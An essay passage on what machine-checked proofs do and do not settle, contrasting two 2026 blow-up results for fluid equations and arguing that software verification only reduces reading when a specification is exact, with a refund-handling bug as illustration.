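Two results about the equations of fluid flow show why the exact statement being proved matters. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had a computer-checked proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, as the mathematician Terence Tao described on his blog, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. Someone could tell the results apart by reading the two statements, but not by knowing only that software had accepted both proofs.

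Mathematicians may still want to read the proof to learn why the result is true or to use its ideas elsewhere. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. That work helps people understand the result, but they no longer have to do it before accepting the result as correct.

Software can reduce reading in this way only when someone can state exactly what the output should do. That is possible for a program but not for a report on a company's prospects, and even a program's specification may be incomplete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, code that mishandled refunds passed the automatic checks because they didn't test for refunds. A formal proof that the code met a specification that also omitted refunds would have missed the error too. A reviewer would have to read the specification closely enough to notice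 the omission, which could be much quicker than reading the code but would still require knowing what the program is for.
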